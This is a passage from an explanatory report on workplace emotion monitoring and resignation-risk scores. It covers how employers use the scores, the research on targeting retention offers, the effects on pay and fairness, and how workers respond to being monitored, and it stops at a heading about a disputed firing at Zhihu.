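Employees could also decide together, through a union or a works council (a body they elect to represent them in dealings with their employer). If the union or council negotiates the terms of monitoring, no individual has to refuse in front of her manager. The representatives can hire a technical expert, demand evidence that the software works, and insist on an end date. They can also threaten to withhold agreement for the whole workforce, which is much harder to ignore than one worker's objection.

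Article 88 of the GDPR allows EU countries to set more specific rules on employee data through legislation or collective agreements. These rules must include safeguards for workers. The Article 29 Working Party also recommends that a representative sample of employees help write and evaluate monitoring policies. Such consultation is weaker than a negotiated agreement because the employer can disregard the employees' views.

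Collective agreement fails where workers have no union or works council, or where their representatives are too weak to refuse. It can also fail a minority who bear most of the harm. For example, 80% of a workforce might vote for voice monitoring in return for a pay rise, even if the software often mistakes the dialect of the other 20% for anger.

There is little evidence yet on how well collective agreements handle emotion monitoring, so the case for them rests mainly on the advantages of bargaining as a group. These agreements can also preserve individual choice. For example, a works council could negotiate rules that let each employee refuse monitoring and prevent managers from seeing who refused.

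## What do employers do with resignation scores, and who loses?

Employers that talk publicly about resignation scores say they use them to start conversations and persuade people to stay. A manager could also treat a high score as a reason to withhold training or pick someone for redundancy, and companies have little reason to publicise that. Even raises can be unfair if they go to the people most likely to leave, because equally good employees who can't easily find another job are passed over.

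### From a score to a decision

Suppose a hospital's software estimates that Omar, a radiographer, has a 70% chance of resigning within a year. His manager could ask him how work is going, offer him a raise, or change his shifts so that he can collect his children from school. She could also start looking for a replacement early, so that patients don't have to wait if he leaves.

She also has one place on a $4,000 training course, which pays for itself only if the trainee stays for two years. If she believes Omar's score, she will probably send someone else. She may keep him off a long project for the same reason. She can do this without any ill will toward him, and he may never learn why she passed him over.

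If the hospital later cuts jobs, the score could hurt people whether it is high or low. The manager might choose Omar first because he seems disloyal. Or she might keep him, expecting him to leave soon without severance pay, and cut a colleague who wanted to stay. Even where the law bans dismissal by software alone, a manager can look at the score and make the decision herself.

### What employers say they do

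iQor's *Leveraging Machine Learning to Predict Employee Attrition Risks and Guide Retention Interventions* describes the routine at a company that runs customer-service centres for other businesses. Its software scores all 40,000 employees every week. When someone's estimated chance of leaving reaches 65%, the operations team receives that person's name, along with the names of their supervisor and a more senior manager. The senior manager has to arrange a meeting called the "Touch Base", follow a set guide and report the results.

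Alerting managers above the supervisor makes sense, since the supervisor may be the reason the employee wants to leave. It also means several people hear about every false alarm.

The chocolate maker Hershey built a model to predict resignations from data on employees' managers, year-on-year performance and commuting distance, according to the business publication Raconteur. Hershey's director of advanced analytics said it was right about 87% of the time, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people leave. She said the predictions let personnel staff and leaders "take action". Choosing that action is often difficult, and Raconteur suggests that personnel departments' lack of good ideas may limit these tools more than the law does. Ken Lahti of SHL, which sells psychometric tests, thought that alerts come too late because people "quit long before they leave".

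Both accounts come from the employers themselves, so they are poor evidence about how often managers use scores against people.

### What inventors propose

Patent applications describe the intended uses more openly. Boyd and Andalibi (2023), in *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, searched US applications in December 2020 and found 879 for software that detects or analyses emotions. Of these, 86 mentioned using it on workers or job candidates. The applications dated from 1998 to 2020, and IBM had filed 16 of them. Boyd and Andalibi read each one in full and recorded what data it used, what it claimed to detect and what was supposed to happen after detection.

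The most common outcome was a chart or report (36 applications), followed by recommendations to the worker (24). But 23 applications proposed actions that could directly affect someone's employment. In 19, the expected uses included performance evaluations, sometimes based on a single kind of data, such as phone calls or facial expressions. One application described a system that would track tiredness, stress, anger and disrespect, and proposed using the results for "laying-off underperforming employees". Another listed "riotous" and "murderous" among the moods its system could detect, and proposed alerting the police.

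Some of the systems looked only for negative emotions, such as anger, and none looked only for success. A system that detects only negative emotions can produce evidence against an employee but none in their favor. About half of the applications (41) did not describe the data used to train the software, so a reader can't judge whether it would work.

These patent applications concern emotion recognition, not resignation scores. Applicants also list as many uses as they can to make a patent broad. Boyd and Andalibi included applications that mentioned the workplace only as an example. The study shows that inventors have thought of using emotion data to dismiss people, but not that any employer has done so.

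### How a harmful response makes a prediction come true

Suppose a model flags 100 employees, each of whom really has a 20% chance of leaving. If managers do nothing, about 20 will leave. If managers keep them off good projects and out of training, and this raises the chance to 40%, about 40 will leave. The share of correct flags has doubled, although the software is no better at predicting. The employer has driven out about 20 people who would have stayed, and their departures look like correct predictions in its records.

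The next model will learn from those records. If the first model exaggerated the resignation risk for people with long commutes, managers' treatment of those people has produced data that appears to support the exaggerated estimate.

When managers respond helpfully to a resignation score, flagged employees stay and the prediction looks wrong. An employer that judges the software by how many flagged employees leave will therefore rate it highest where managers treat them worst, because bad treatment drives them out.

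Boyd and Andalibi describe a similar risk with a proposal to play calming music or videos to factory workers who look angry. If the system keeps misreading a Black worker's face as angry, it will keep interrupting him, and he may eventually become angry. Other applications would send more and more angry callers to the agents who handle them best, which could exhaust those agents. A resignation model might later flag them as likely to leave without anyone realising that the call routing was the reason.

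### Why the people most likely to leave may be the wrong ones to target

A resignation score estimates how likely someone is to leave if nothing changes. To decide who should get a retention offer, an employer needs to know how much the offer would reduce that likelihood. The two numbers can be very different, as in this invented example.

| Employee | Chance of leaving without an offer | Chance with an offer | Reduction |
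|---|---|---|---|
| Priya, whose husband has a job abroad | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Jonas, who is bored and looking around | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| Ruth, who is settled | 5% | 4% | 1 point |

A manager who followed the scores would make the offer to Priya and lose Jonas.

An employer can estimate how much an offer reduces resignations in a group by making the offer to a random half of similar employees and comparing how many in each half leave. Past resignations alone don't provide this estimate. Nobody can observe the reduction for one person, because she either gets the offer or doesn't.

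The best-known evidence comes from customers. It applies to employees only by analogy, since leaving a job is a much bigger decision than cancelling a phone contract. The analogy is natural, though, because analysts borrowed many of their methods for predicting resignations from marketing. *Employee turnover prediction and retention policies design* (2017) argues that techniques for predicting which customers will leave transfer easily to employees.

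In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) used two field experiments to test whether companies should aim retention offers at the customers most likely to leave. One was at a wireless provider and the other at a membership organisation (Grewal, 2019, *Ascarza’s “Retention Futility”*). In simulations based on both, choosing customers by their likely response to the offer prevented more departures than choosing them by their risk of leaving. Ascarza concluded that some retention programmes fail because companies target the wrong people, even when the offer is good.

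*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) found something similar among more than 53,000 college students in New York. Emails and texts reminding students to renew their financial aid raised the share who applied on time in 2017 from 37% to 43%. The paper then estimated the effect of reminding only some students. Choosing those least likely to apply did very poorly, and the best targets were those with a middling chance of applying. Reminding the half of students who were the best targets would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

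People with a middling chance of leaving may respond most to a conversation. Suppose it halves an employee's odds of leaving (the chance of leaving divided by the chance of staying). For someone with a 50% chance of leaving, the odds fall from 1 to 0.5, and the chance falls to 33%. For someone with a 95% chance, the odds fall from 19 to 9.5, and the chance falls to about 90%. A model with this kind of constant effect on the odds fitted the student data well, though Athey and colleagues warn that the pattern varies from case to case.

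Targeting people by their risk of leaving can still help. In *Target the Ego or Target the Group*, a telecommunications company called a random selection of the customers it expected to lose, and the calls cut departures by 1.9 percentage points from 17.2%. Calls to other customers might have helped more.

Contacting people can also backfire. *The perils of proactive churn prevention using plan recommendations* reports an experiment that encouraged customers to switch to cheaper plans. Over the next three months, 10% of those customers left, compared with 6% of the control group. One explanation is that the campaign led customers who would otherwise have stayed out of habit to reconsider. A manager who asks a contented employee what it would take to keep her may likewise prompt her to find out what other firms pay.

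Some retention software recommends changes as well as scoring employees. *How to make them stay?* (2023) describes a method that draws such recommendations from a model trained on historical data. But suppose employees who attended training left less often because managers mainly sent their most committed staff. The model might then recommend training for everyone, even though that might not reduce resignations.

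*The effectiveness of employee retention through an uplift modeling approach* (Rombaut and Guerry, 2020) addresses the right question. It uses personnel data to estimate which retention measures work for which employees. On average, pay and recognition reduced turnover, while training and flexibility did not. Personnel data can mislead here too, because managers tend to give raises to people they value, who may have other reasons to stay.

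### Trials with employees

*Managerial Attention, Employee Attrition, and Productivity* (Wu and Liu, 2021) reports a trial that comes close to testing risk-based targeting on employees. It covered 157 stores of a Chinese spa chain with more than 10,000 workers, about 13% of whom left each month. For six months, managers in two groups of stores received a weekly list of workers to talk to privately for 15 to 20 minutes. In one group, the list contained the workers with the lowest scores on a mood survey, who were also more likely to leave. In the other, it contained workers picked at random. Stores in a third group carried on as usual.

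Random conversations cut the monthly resignation rate by 1.61 percentage points, or about 12%. Targeted ones cut it by 0.81 points, which could easily be chance. The gap between the two methods could also be chance, as the main results compare each method with the control stores and don't prove that the methods differ. The researchers registered the trial in June 2019, two months after it began, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Managerial Attention, Attrition, and Employee Productivity* (2019).

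Wu and Liu think workers ask themselves why the manager wants to talk. In a later survey of 4,031 people, 55% thought a manager who talked to them at random would genuinely care about them, while 47% thought so if the manager came when they were down or unproductive. If this explanation is right, iQor's meetings may become less effective once employees learn that a score triggers them.

The targeted conversations raised job satisfaction about twice as much as the random ones. They also reduced stress and improved mental health, while the random ones had no measurable effect on either. An employer's choice between them might therefore depend on whether it wanted to prevent resignations or help unhappy staff. The lists came from workers' own survey answers, so the trial did not test software that infers moods or calculates resignation scores.

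Two other trials cut resignations without ranking anyone by risk. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports a trial with 1,612 employees of Trip.com, the travel company where Liang works. Employees born on odd-numbered days of the month could work from home two days a week, while the rest came in every day. Over six months, 4.8% of the first group resigned, compared with 7.2% of the second. Among women, the figures were 4.2% and 9.2%. Managers' resignations did not fall, and the researchers found no effect on performance reviews or promotions over two years.

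This seems to conflict with Rombaut and Guerry's finding that flexibility made no difference. Flexibility may have meant different things in the two studies, but random assignment makes the Trip.com result much better evidence of cause and effect.

In *Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover, and Performance*, the chief executive of a retail chain asked some store managers to "do what they can" to reduce resignations. The resignation rate was a fifth to a quarter lower for nine months. The effect then faded but returned after a reminder. The managers spent more time on their staff and less on customers, with no effect on sales. Neither trial compared its approach with a resignation score, but an employer thinking of buying one could try these cheaper measures first.

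### Why raises follow outside options

Suppose a company has two equally productive employees, Laura and Grace. Replacing either would cost $40,000, and a $5,000 raise would halve either one's chance of leaving this year. Laura has a 30% chance of leaving, while Grace has a 5% chance because she cares for her mother and needs a job near home.

| | Laura | Grace |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving without a raise | 30% | 5% |
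| Chance of leaving with a raise | 15% | 2.5% |
| Expected saving | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of the raise | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Net result for the company | +$1,000 | −$4,000 |

The expected saving is the fall in the chance of leaving multiplied by the replacement cost. For Laura, this is 0.15 × $40,000, or $6,000. A company that wants to save money will give the raise to Laura rather than Grace, although they do equally good work. With these figures, a raise pays for itself only if the employee's chance of leaving is above 25%.

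Being better at her job might not help Grace, because her raise would break even only if replacing her cost $200,000, five times as much as replacing Laura. The pay gap also lasts. If both salaries later rise by 3% a year, Laura will have earned about $57,000 more than Grace after ten years.

Employers matched rival offers long before they had software, and nothing is obviously wrong with Laura's raise. But an employee's options used to stay private until she revealed them, usually by mentioning another offer. Resignation scores let an employer estimate everyone's options without asking. Since most people have low scores, the software may save the company more money by identifying who will stay without a raise than who needs one to stay.

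### Who gets passed over

Some people find it hard to change jobs for reasons unrelated to how well they work. Carers like Grace may need short commutes and predictable hours. A worker whose visa depends on her employer may need a new sponsor as well as a new job. A disabled employee may have spent years arranging suitable equipment and hours, and would have to start again elsewhere. Older workers may face employers who prefer younger recruits. If the software correctly predicts that these people are unlikely to leave, it will help their employer underpay them.

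The same groups can also get high scores. Among Trip.com employees who had to come in every day, 9.2% of women resigned, compared with about 6.2% of men, though some of that gap may be chance. People sometimes leave without anything better to go to because they can no longer combine the job with the rest of their lives. At Ashford and St Peter's hospitals, the risk of leaving rose with sick leave, so a model like theirs might give a disabled nurse a higher score. Predicting whom a model will harm requires knowing what managers do with its scores. The nurse might benefit if her employer rewards high scores, but lose her training place if it penalises them.

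Removing sex, age and disability from the data doesn't solve the problem, because other columns can carry much of the same information. Length of service can suggest a person's age, and sick leave can suggest a disability. Commuting distance, which Raconteur lists among Hershey's inputs, depends on where people can afford to live, so it may partly reflect income or race.

Suppose a company employs 500 women and 500 men, and 160 of the women and 40 of the men work part time. The software has no data on anyone's sex, but it gives part-time staff low scores because they seldom leave. If the company gives them no retention raises, 32% of the women miss out because of their hours, compared with 8% of the men. Deleting the column for working hours might not help either, since the software could partly infer them from salaries or login times.

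### Why equal error rates don't fix this

A common fairness test is whether a model makes mistakes equally often for different groups. Suppose a model passes because, in each of two equally productive groups, it flags 70% of the people who would leave and 20% of those who would stay. Group A has many outside options and Group B has few. The company offers a raise to everyone the model flags.

| | Group A | Group B |
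|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would leave without a raise | 300 | 50 |
| Leavers flagged (70%) | 210 | 35 |
| Stayers flagged (20%) | 140 | 190 |
| Offered a raise | 350 | 225 |

Group A gets 125 more raises than Group B, even though the error rates are identical. A perfect model would offer raises to 300 people in Group A and 50 in Group B, doubling the gap to 250. Greater accuracy widens the gap because 190 of Group B's 225 raises came from false alarms.

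Equal error rates are still worth having, since a model that was less accurate for one group could cause further harm. But they only show that the software predicts departures equally well for each group, which doesn't justify paying people according to how easily they could leave.

### What the employer learns about the employee's position

In a pay negotiation, the employee would prefer to keep secret the least she would accept, and the employer the most it would pay. A resignation score gives the employer a clue to the employee's minimum. The employee gets no matching estimate of how much it would cost to replace her or how large a raise her manager could approve.

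Suppose Nadia's work is worth $70,000 a year to her employer. She would stay for $52,000 if she had no other offer, but would need $58,000 if she had one. The employer thinks the two cases are equally likely. Paying $58,000 keeps her for certain and leaves the employer $12,000. Paying $52,000 leaves it $18,000, but only if she has no other offer, so the average is $9,000. The employer therefore offers $58,000.

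Then the company buys software that gives Nadia a low score, and the employer becomes 90% sure that she would accept $52,000. That offer is now worth 0.9 × $18,000, or $16,200 on average, so the employer makes it. Nadia's work hasn't changed, but she loses $6,000 a year because her employer is no longer uncertain enough to offer her more.

Scores can also raise pay. If Nadia's work were worth only $62,000, the employer would start with the lower offer, and a high score could lead it to pay more. But this helps people with other offers, who could have mentioned those offers anyway.

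An employer can benefit from resignation scores without singling anyone out. If a whole department has low scores, the company can freeze pay there and expect few people to leave. Showing managers only team averages protects individual privacy fairly well in large groups, but it would not prevent this.

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) describes how employers use software to direct, evaluate and discipline workers, including by rewarding some and replacing others. A resignation score can link evaluation to discipline, because a manager can reward or penalize workers based on it.

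*On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) examines individualised pay among ride-hailing drivers, who can earn different amounts for broadly similar work. Their pay is based on changing formulas that use data such as location, demand and their own behaviour. Salaried employees negotiate much less often, so their pay is unlikely to change from hour to hour. But an employer that set raises by resignation score would also be paying people differently for the same work, using data employees can't see.

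Showing employees their own scores would remove only part of the employer's advantage. Nadia would learn that her employer expects her to stay, but not how much it would pay to keep her. She might try to raise her score by updating her online profile and reading job advertisements on her work laptop. If enough of her colleagues did the same, the scores would stop being useful.

### When scores could help neglected staff

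Managers already hand out raises unfairly, often giving more money to people who threaten to leave and overlooking those who quietly do good work. A resignation score might draw attention to a nurse who has had no promotion in six years and would never complain about it. The spa trial gives this argument some support, since conversations with the unhappiest workers improved their wellbeing.

For this to work, a high score must lead to help and never to a penalty. The people who see it should therefore have no say in promotions, training places or redundancies. That is hard to arrange because the manager who could lighten someone's workload usually has a say in all three. Employers could instead send the score to an adviser outside the employee's chain of command, who could offer help and pass on only what the employee agrees to share.

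The employer also has to test whether its help works by trying it on a random selection of staff. It should set pay by the job and the quality of the work, so that low scorers don't fund other people's raises. It can check this by comparing raises for people with similar jobs and performance but different scores.

Even then, the software would miss people like Grace, who may be badly neglected but can't afford to leave. Measures that cover everyone are more likely to reach them. At Trip.com, women were less likely than men to volunteer for the home-working trial, perhaps because they feared it would hurt their careers, yet their resignations fell the most when the company included them anyway. An employer looking for neglected staff can also search its personnel files for everyone who has had no raise, promotion or training in three years. That list would include both Grace and the nurse,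 and the employer wouldn't have to predict whether either was about to resign.

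## How do employees respond to emotion monitoring?

Many people tell researchers they fear that emotion monitoring at work would invade their privacy or that managers would use it against them, though some also hope it would get them help. Some workers who know that software is scoring them hide their feelings, which makes the scores less reliable. Others say they would resign, but researchers have much better evidence on stress and attitudes than on how many people actually leave.

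### Hopes and fears

Corvite and colleagues surveyed 395 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 289 formed a sample that matched the US population on age, sex and race. The researchers recruited another 106 because they were people of colour, were transgender or non-binary, or had experience of mental illness. Participants first rated how comfortable they would be with an employer detecting their emotions for each of 14 purposes, such as diagnosing mental illness early. They then described the benefits and risks in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into themes.

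| Expected benefit | Share | Expected harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More support from the employer | 30.6% | Loss of privacy | 50.9% |
| Early detection of health problems | 15.9% | Wrong inferences | 36.0% |
| Better management of work | 15.4% | Unjust decisions, such as firing | 33.4% |
| A safer workplace | 10.9% | Bias against marginalised groups | 15.9% |
| Less biased decisions | 3.0% | Worse performance at work | 8.1% |

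About 32% saw no benefit to themselves at all.

These percentages include only what people thought to write down. Someone who didn't mention unjust firing might have said it worried them if asked, so the true shares are probably higher. The 14 purposes also sounded helpful, which may have prompted people to think of benefits. Participants didn't need to have a job or any experience of emotion monitoring, so their answers mostly reflect what they imagine.

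Employees' hopes and fears often concerned the same information. One full-time employee hoped software would alert his employer when he was overworked and burnt out. Another thought employers could easily use the technology to fire people with mental health problems or deny them raises. Corvite and colleagues explain this with a theory that technology amplifies what an organisation already wants to do. In this view, monitoring helps managers who want to lighten workloads find the people who need it, but it also helps managers who want to get rid of people with depression identify them.

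More accurate software would remove only some of these worries. One woman with several mental health conditions feared discrimination if her employer found out about them, and more accurate software would make that discovery more likely.

### Emotional labour and emotional privacy

Many jobs already require people to produce or suppress feelings to show the emotion the job demands, which the sociologist Arlie Hochschild called emotional labour. For example, a receptionist may have to stay friendly while a customer insults her. This can exhaust employees even when nobody is monitoring them.

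Roemmich and colleagues found that emotion AI can be used to enforce emotional labor, the work of managing one's emotions to meet an employer's expectations. In 2021, they interviewed 15 workers for about 90 minutes each. Six knew about emotion AI in their workplace and described their own experiences. The other nine imagined that the monitoring their employer already used, such as security cameras, could also detect emotions.

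One of the six, a customer service representative, said the system would prompt her to smile more if it rated her as not "perky enough". She is a Black woman, and some customers refused her help because of her race, but she still had to sound upbeat throughout the call. Another was a teacher whose employer analysed her voice and face during remote lessons, told teachers when they weren't expressing themselves "the right way" and warned that they might not be rehired. She eventually felt that she wasn't allowed even to have negative feelings at work.

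Emotional labour can also protect people. A worker who smiles while her manager announces a bad policy keeps her opinion to herself. The teacher controlled her face and lowered her voice partly to hide from her employer that she disagreed with a lesson plan. Roemmich and colleagues argue that emotion AI erodes what they call "emotional privacy" by trying to detect the feelings behind the smile. Awumey, Das and Forlizzi (2024) raise a similar concern about tracking brainwaves and facial expressions, which gives managers information about inner states that only the worker used to have.

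Current software is probably much worse at detecting emotions than the workers feared, but Roemmich and colleagues point out that much of the harm doesn't depend on accuracy. If the teacher believes that software can detect her annoyance, she will guard against showing it, whether or not the software works.

People may want to keep good feelings private too. Another teacher said she didn't think anybody needed to know that she was really happy in her job. She has a practical reason to keep that private, because an employer who knows she loves her job may see less need to give her a raise.

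Fifteen interviews can reveal kinds of harm but not how common they are. Most of the six workers who had experienced emotion AI dealt with the public, so they had to manage their feelings long before the software arrived. A programmer who doesn't have to control her expression at work might mind the monitoring less, or might resent having to start. Das Swain and colleagues have studied how information workers see software that infers performance and wellbeing from passively collected data. The technology company Cisco partly funded that work, according to Georgia Tech (2023).

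### How masking degrades the data

In the survey by Corvite and colleagues, 30 of the 395 participants volunteered that they would change how they behaved or felt to satisfy the software. One would "fake a smile or otherwise try to fool the software" to hide her mental state from her employer. Another, who is disabled, expected to spend a "massive amount of energy masking", even when alone in the office. They thought the effort would hurt their productivity, and that the software would keep flagging them if the masking failed.

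Employees can also avoid the channels their employer monitors. A call-centre worker told Roemmich and colleagues that he and his coworkers complained about the emotion tracking only in person, so that the company would have no record of their complaints. A program that scored their messages would have missed these complaints.

Employees who mask their feelings can make the software's flags less accurate. In a hypothetical company of 200 employees, 40 are unhappy. The software flags 24 of them and mistakenly flags 32 of the other 160, so 43% of its flags are correct. Then the staff find out about the monitoring, and half of the 24 learn to look cheerful enough to avoid being flagged. The software now flags 12 unhappy employees and the same 32 others, so only 27% of its flags are correct.

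When employees hide their unhappiness, the company sees fewer flags and may conclude that morale has improved, even though pretending has made people more tired. The unhappy employees it still flags are those who are worst at pretending, perhaps because they are exhausted or have a disability that makes it harder.

Retraining the software on faces that hide emotion would not easily solve this. The developer would need to know how each person really felt, and employees would have to reveal their feelings to the employer they were hiding them from.

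Masking is a particular problem for predicting resignations because an employee who has a job offer but hasn't yet given notice has a strong reason to look content. Masking might explain some of the joyful days that WELD recorded in leavers' last month.

Employees can't hide their feelings from a system they don't know about, so covert monitoring may produce better data for a while, which gives employers a reason to keep it secret. But once staff discover it, they may suspect every camera in the building, including those that record only for security.

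### Stress, satisfaction and performance

Much more research exists on electronic monitoring in general, such as tracking computer use or recording calls. The large reviews by König's and Ravid's teams, which found little or no benefit to performance, also cover stress and satisfaction. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an early version of Ravid's review, covered 17,512 people in 73 samples. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples. The table gives the average correlation between monitoring and each outcome, where 0 means no relationship and a minus sign means monitored people scored lower.

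| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Performance | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Sense that privacy was invaded | 0.34 | not covered |
| Counterproductive behaviour | not covered | 0.09 |

The reviews agree most clearly about stress. A correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress is small. If half of a workforce were monitored, about 59% of the monitored employees would be more stressed than the typical unmonitored one, compared with 50% if monitoring and stress were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.19, the share would be about 65%. Siegel and colleagues argue that even a small effect could matter to someone whose employer monitors them for hours every day over many years.

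The results for satisfaction are less consistent. Siegel and colleagues suggest that counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting time online or breaking the employer's rules, may be retaliation for being distrusted, but employers may also monitor more closely where staff already misbehave.

It is also uncertain whether monitoring causes stress. Siegel and colleagues found no link between the two in laboratory studies, but a correlation of 0.16 in workplace studies. The link may be absent in laboratories because a student doing a five-minute task has little to lose. But the workplace studies rarely assigned monitoring at random, and many took place in call centres, where the work may be stressful even without monitoring.

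The reviews are also weak evidence about emotion monitoring. Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues included date from 2009 or earlier. Ravid and colleagues rank the monitoring of thoughts, feelings and physiology as the most invasive kind, but they took this ranking from their own earlier theory. In their data, monitoring was associated with more stress whatever it targeted, and the association did not differ significantly between the targets they could compare. These studies therefore don't establish that emotion monitoring is more stressful than counting keystrokes, though it may well be.

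A newer review of AI hazards at work, *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, describes emotion recognition as intrusive, but cites a single source for this. It also links AI monitoring and management in general to lower autonomy and trust.

### Do people mind software more than a human supervisor?

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments comparing monitoring by AI with monitoring by a person. None was specifically about emotion monitoring.

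In the first study, 107 people recalled one experience of being monitored by AI and one of being monitored by a person. Their average wish to resist, on a seven-point scale, was 3.54 for AI and 2.93 for a person. Resistance included criticising the monitoring, avoiding it, trying to game it, and looking for an organisation that didn't use it. However, the two experiences could differ in many other ways; for example, someone might have compared a strict exam program with a kind boss.

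In the next two experiments, the participants, mostly students, all joined a Zoom call and thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. After three minutes, the monitor told them they weren't coming up with enough ideas. The AI feed was really a Zoom account the researchers had created, so any difference between the groups came from what participants believed about it.

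In a study of 157 students, 31% of those monitored by AI criticised the monitoring afterwards, compared with 7% of those monitored by a research assistant. When the students then worked alone for five minutes, the AI group produced an average of 6.1 ideas and the other group 8.4. These differences may partly reflect how the students were contacted, because the research assistant had joined the call to speak to them, whereas the AI had sent a written message.

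Schlund and Zitek therefore repeated the experiment with 117 people, using written messages in both groups and keeping both monitors on the call throughout. The gaps narrowed but remained. About 12% criticised the AI, and nobody criticised the person. Participants averaged 6.2 ideas when monitored by the AI and 7.7 when monitored by the person.

Schlund and Zitek interpret the drop in ideas as resistance by people who felt less free. However, feeling less free helped to explain the extra criticism but not this drop. Participants may have found the AI more distracting, or been less willing to work hard for it. The task lasted only a few minutes, so it is hard to know whether employees would get used to AI monitoring or come to hate it.

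### Does monitoring make people resign?

Using emotion monitoring to improve retention could instead increase resignations if it makes people want to leave. Most of the evidence on this is about what people say they would do.

In the fourth experiment by Schlund and Zitek, 814 people imagined selling products by telephone. They were told that an algorithm or a person would analyse some of their calls, either to evaluate them or to give them feedback to help them develop. They then rated how much they would want to quit, from 1 to 7.

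| Who analyses the calls | To evaluate | To help them develop |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Person | 4.92 | 4.55 |

The purpose of the monitoring made more difference than whether a person or an algorithm did it. When the purpose was evaluation, participants who imagined being monitored by an algorithm scored 0.28 points higher on wanting to quit than those who imagined being monitored by a person, but this difference could be due to chance. No group imagined the job without monitoring, so the experiment can't show whether monitoring itself makes people want to leave. All four groups' averages were above the midpoint of the scale, but that may be because few people want to work in telephone sales.

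In the survey by Corvite and colleagues, 14 of the 395 participants volunteered that they would refuse emotion AI, for example by quitting, turning down a job or withholding consent. More might refuse, because the survey didn't ask everyone about it. Some of the 14 might also not follow through. One who said they would never work for such an employer was retired and had no job to lose, and Corvite and colleagues note that many people can't afford to quit.

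The Gartner finding about "overmonitored" employees also concerns intentions. The reviews of electronic monitoring add little. Siegel and colleagues did not examine resignations. In Ravid and colleagues' comparison of monitored and unmonitored workers, the outcome closest to resignation is commitment to the employer, which had a correlation of −0.10 with monitoring. That estimate came from only seven samples, and the true value could plausibly lie between −0.37 and 0.18.

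Evidence that employees actually leave is limited to two second-hand accounts reported by Roemmich and colleagues. A call-centre worker said that a coworker had to leave after not signing a form that allowed the company to track emotions by camera. A healthcare aide described a pregnant coworker whose employer questioned her about negative emotions software had detected. The coworker felt forced to reveal her pregnancy, and the employer later told her to improve or quit. She tried to improve but eventually had to leave.

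No one in such a position has freely chosen to resign, even if the personnel file records a resignation. The second departure might even count as a successful prediction for a resignation model.

Even a small rise in resignations caused by monitoring could cancel out the benefit of a retention tool. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees would resign in a year without the tool. The tool correctly flags 70 of them, and managers persuade one in five of the 70 to stay, so the company keeps 14 people. But the tool monitors the whole workforce, and if that prompts 14 other employees (1.4% of the staff) to leave, the total number of resignations is still 100.

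If monitoring raised the resignation rate from 10% to 11.4%, the company would probably never notice. It would need to compare more than 7,500 monitored employees with as many unmonitored ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. But managers would remember the people they had persuaded to stay, so the tool could look successful even if it had no overall effect.

People who object strongly to emotion monitoring may never apply, so resignation figures would miss some of the losses. Others may leave soon after monitoring begins. A survey of the remaining staff a year later could then overstate how well employees accept it, because those who objected most may already have left.

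A large employer could properly test how monitoring affects resignations by introducing it in a random half of its offices and comparing the two halves. It would also have to tell staff about the monitoring, since a covert trial would show only how people behave before they find out.

### What makes monitoring more acceptable

People who welcomed emotion AI usually attached conditions. One participant in the survey by Corvite and colleagues thought it could help if employers were fair and understanding about mental health and provided accommodations. Another, who has obsessive-compulsive disorder, wanted early warning of a relapse so they could act sooner. Safety was another reason to accept it. A production supervisor told Roemmich and colleagues that detecting fatigue could prevent accidents around dangerous machinery, even though she worried that software would misread her stern face.

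Surveys of European workers show a similar pattern for workplace AI in general. *Beyond Positive Response Rates* reports that workers tend to view AI more favourably when it improves efficiency or safety than when employers use it for monitoring or punishment.

Ravid and colleagues concluded that employers who monitor more transparently and less invasively can expect better attitudes from their workers. But employees who know when they are being monitored also know when to mask their feelings. Employers can get honest expressions of feeling, and therefore useful data, only if employees believe that looking unhappy won't hurt them.

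Using the results to help employees develop might make that easier to believe. In the telephone-sales experiment, this purpose reduced the wish to quit by 0.86 points when an algorithm did the monitoring and by 0.37 points when a person did. Schlund and Zitek had expected the larger effect for algorithms, partly because a person who gives feedback may still be judging the employee. However, participants had only a description of the monitoring, while real employees would find out whether their "development" scores were used in their next pay review.

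The reviews offer only weak support for the idea that employees respond better to monitoring when it is meant for their development. Ravid and colleagues found that attitudes were better on average where monitoring was for development, and worse where it was for judging performance or had no stated purpose. But the development result came from only three samples and could easily be due to chance, and none of the development studies measured stress.

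Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring was associated with more stress and less satisfaction when the system gave workers feedback. This comparison is not a fair test of developmental monitoring, because all of the studies without feedback took place in laboratories, while most of those with feedback took place in real workplaces, where monitoring was more strongly linked to stress anyway. Feedback can also mean constant reminders that a worker is behind target rather than useful advice.

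Workers also want control over what their employer learns. One social worker told Roemmich and colleagues that she didn't mind her employer asking how she felt, because she could choose whether to answer. She disliked software that inferred her feelings from how she wrote or how her body responded.

Keeping the results on the employee's device would preserve that choice and suit the respondent who wanted to spot a relapse early. It would be less useful to other respondents in Corvite and colleagues' survey who hoped emotion AI would alert their employer to a problem they found hard to raise themselves. A system could serve both by letting employees choose whether to send each alert to someone who can help.

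## What happened when monitoring of this kind was exposed?

Exposure has led some employers to pay fines, apologise, or suspend or redesign their systems. It has done less to help workers who say they lost their jobs because of monitoring, since they usually can't see how the employer made its decision. The public record contains one disputed case of resignation prediction and very few cases of emotion analysis, so the best evidence about backlash comes from related kinds of monitoring.

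### A disputed firing at Zhihu

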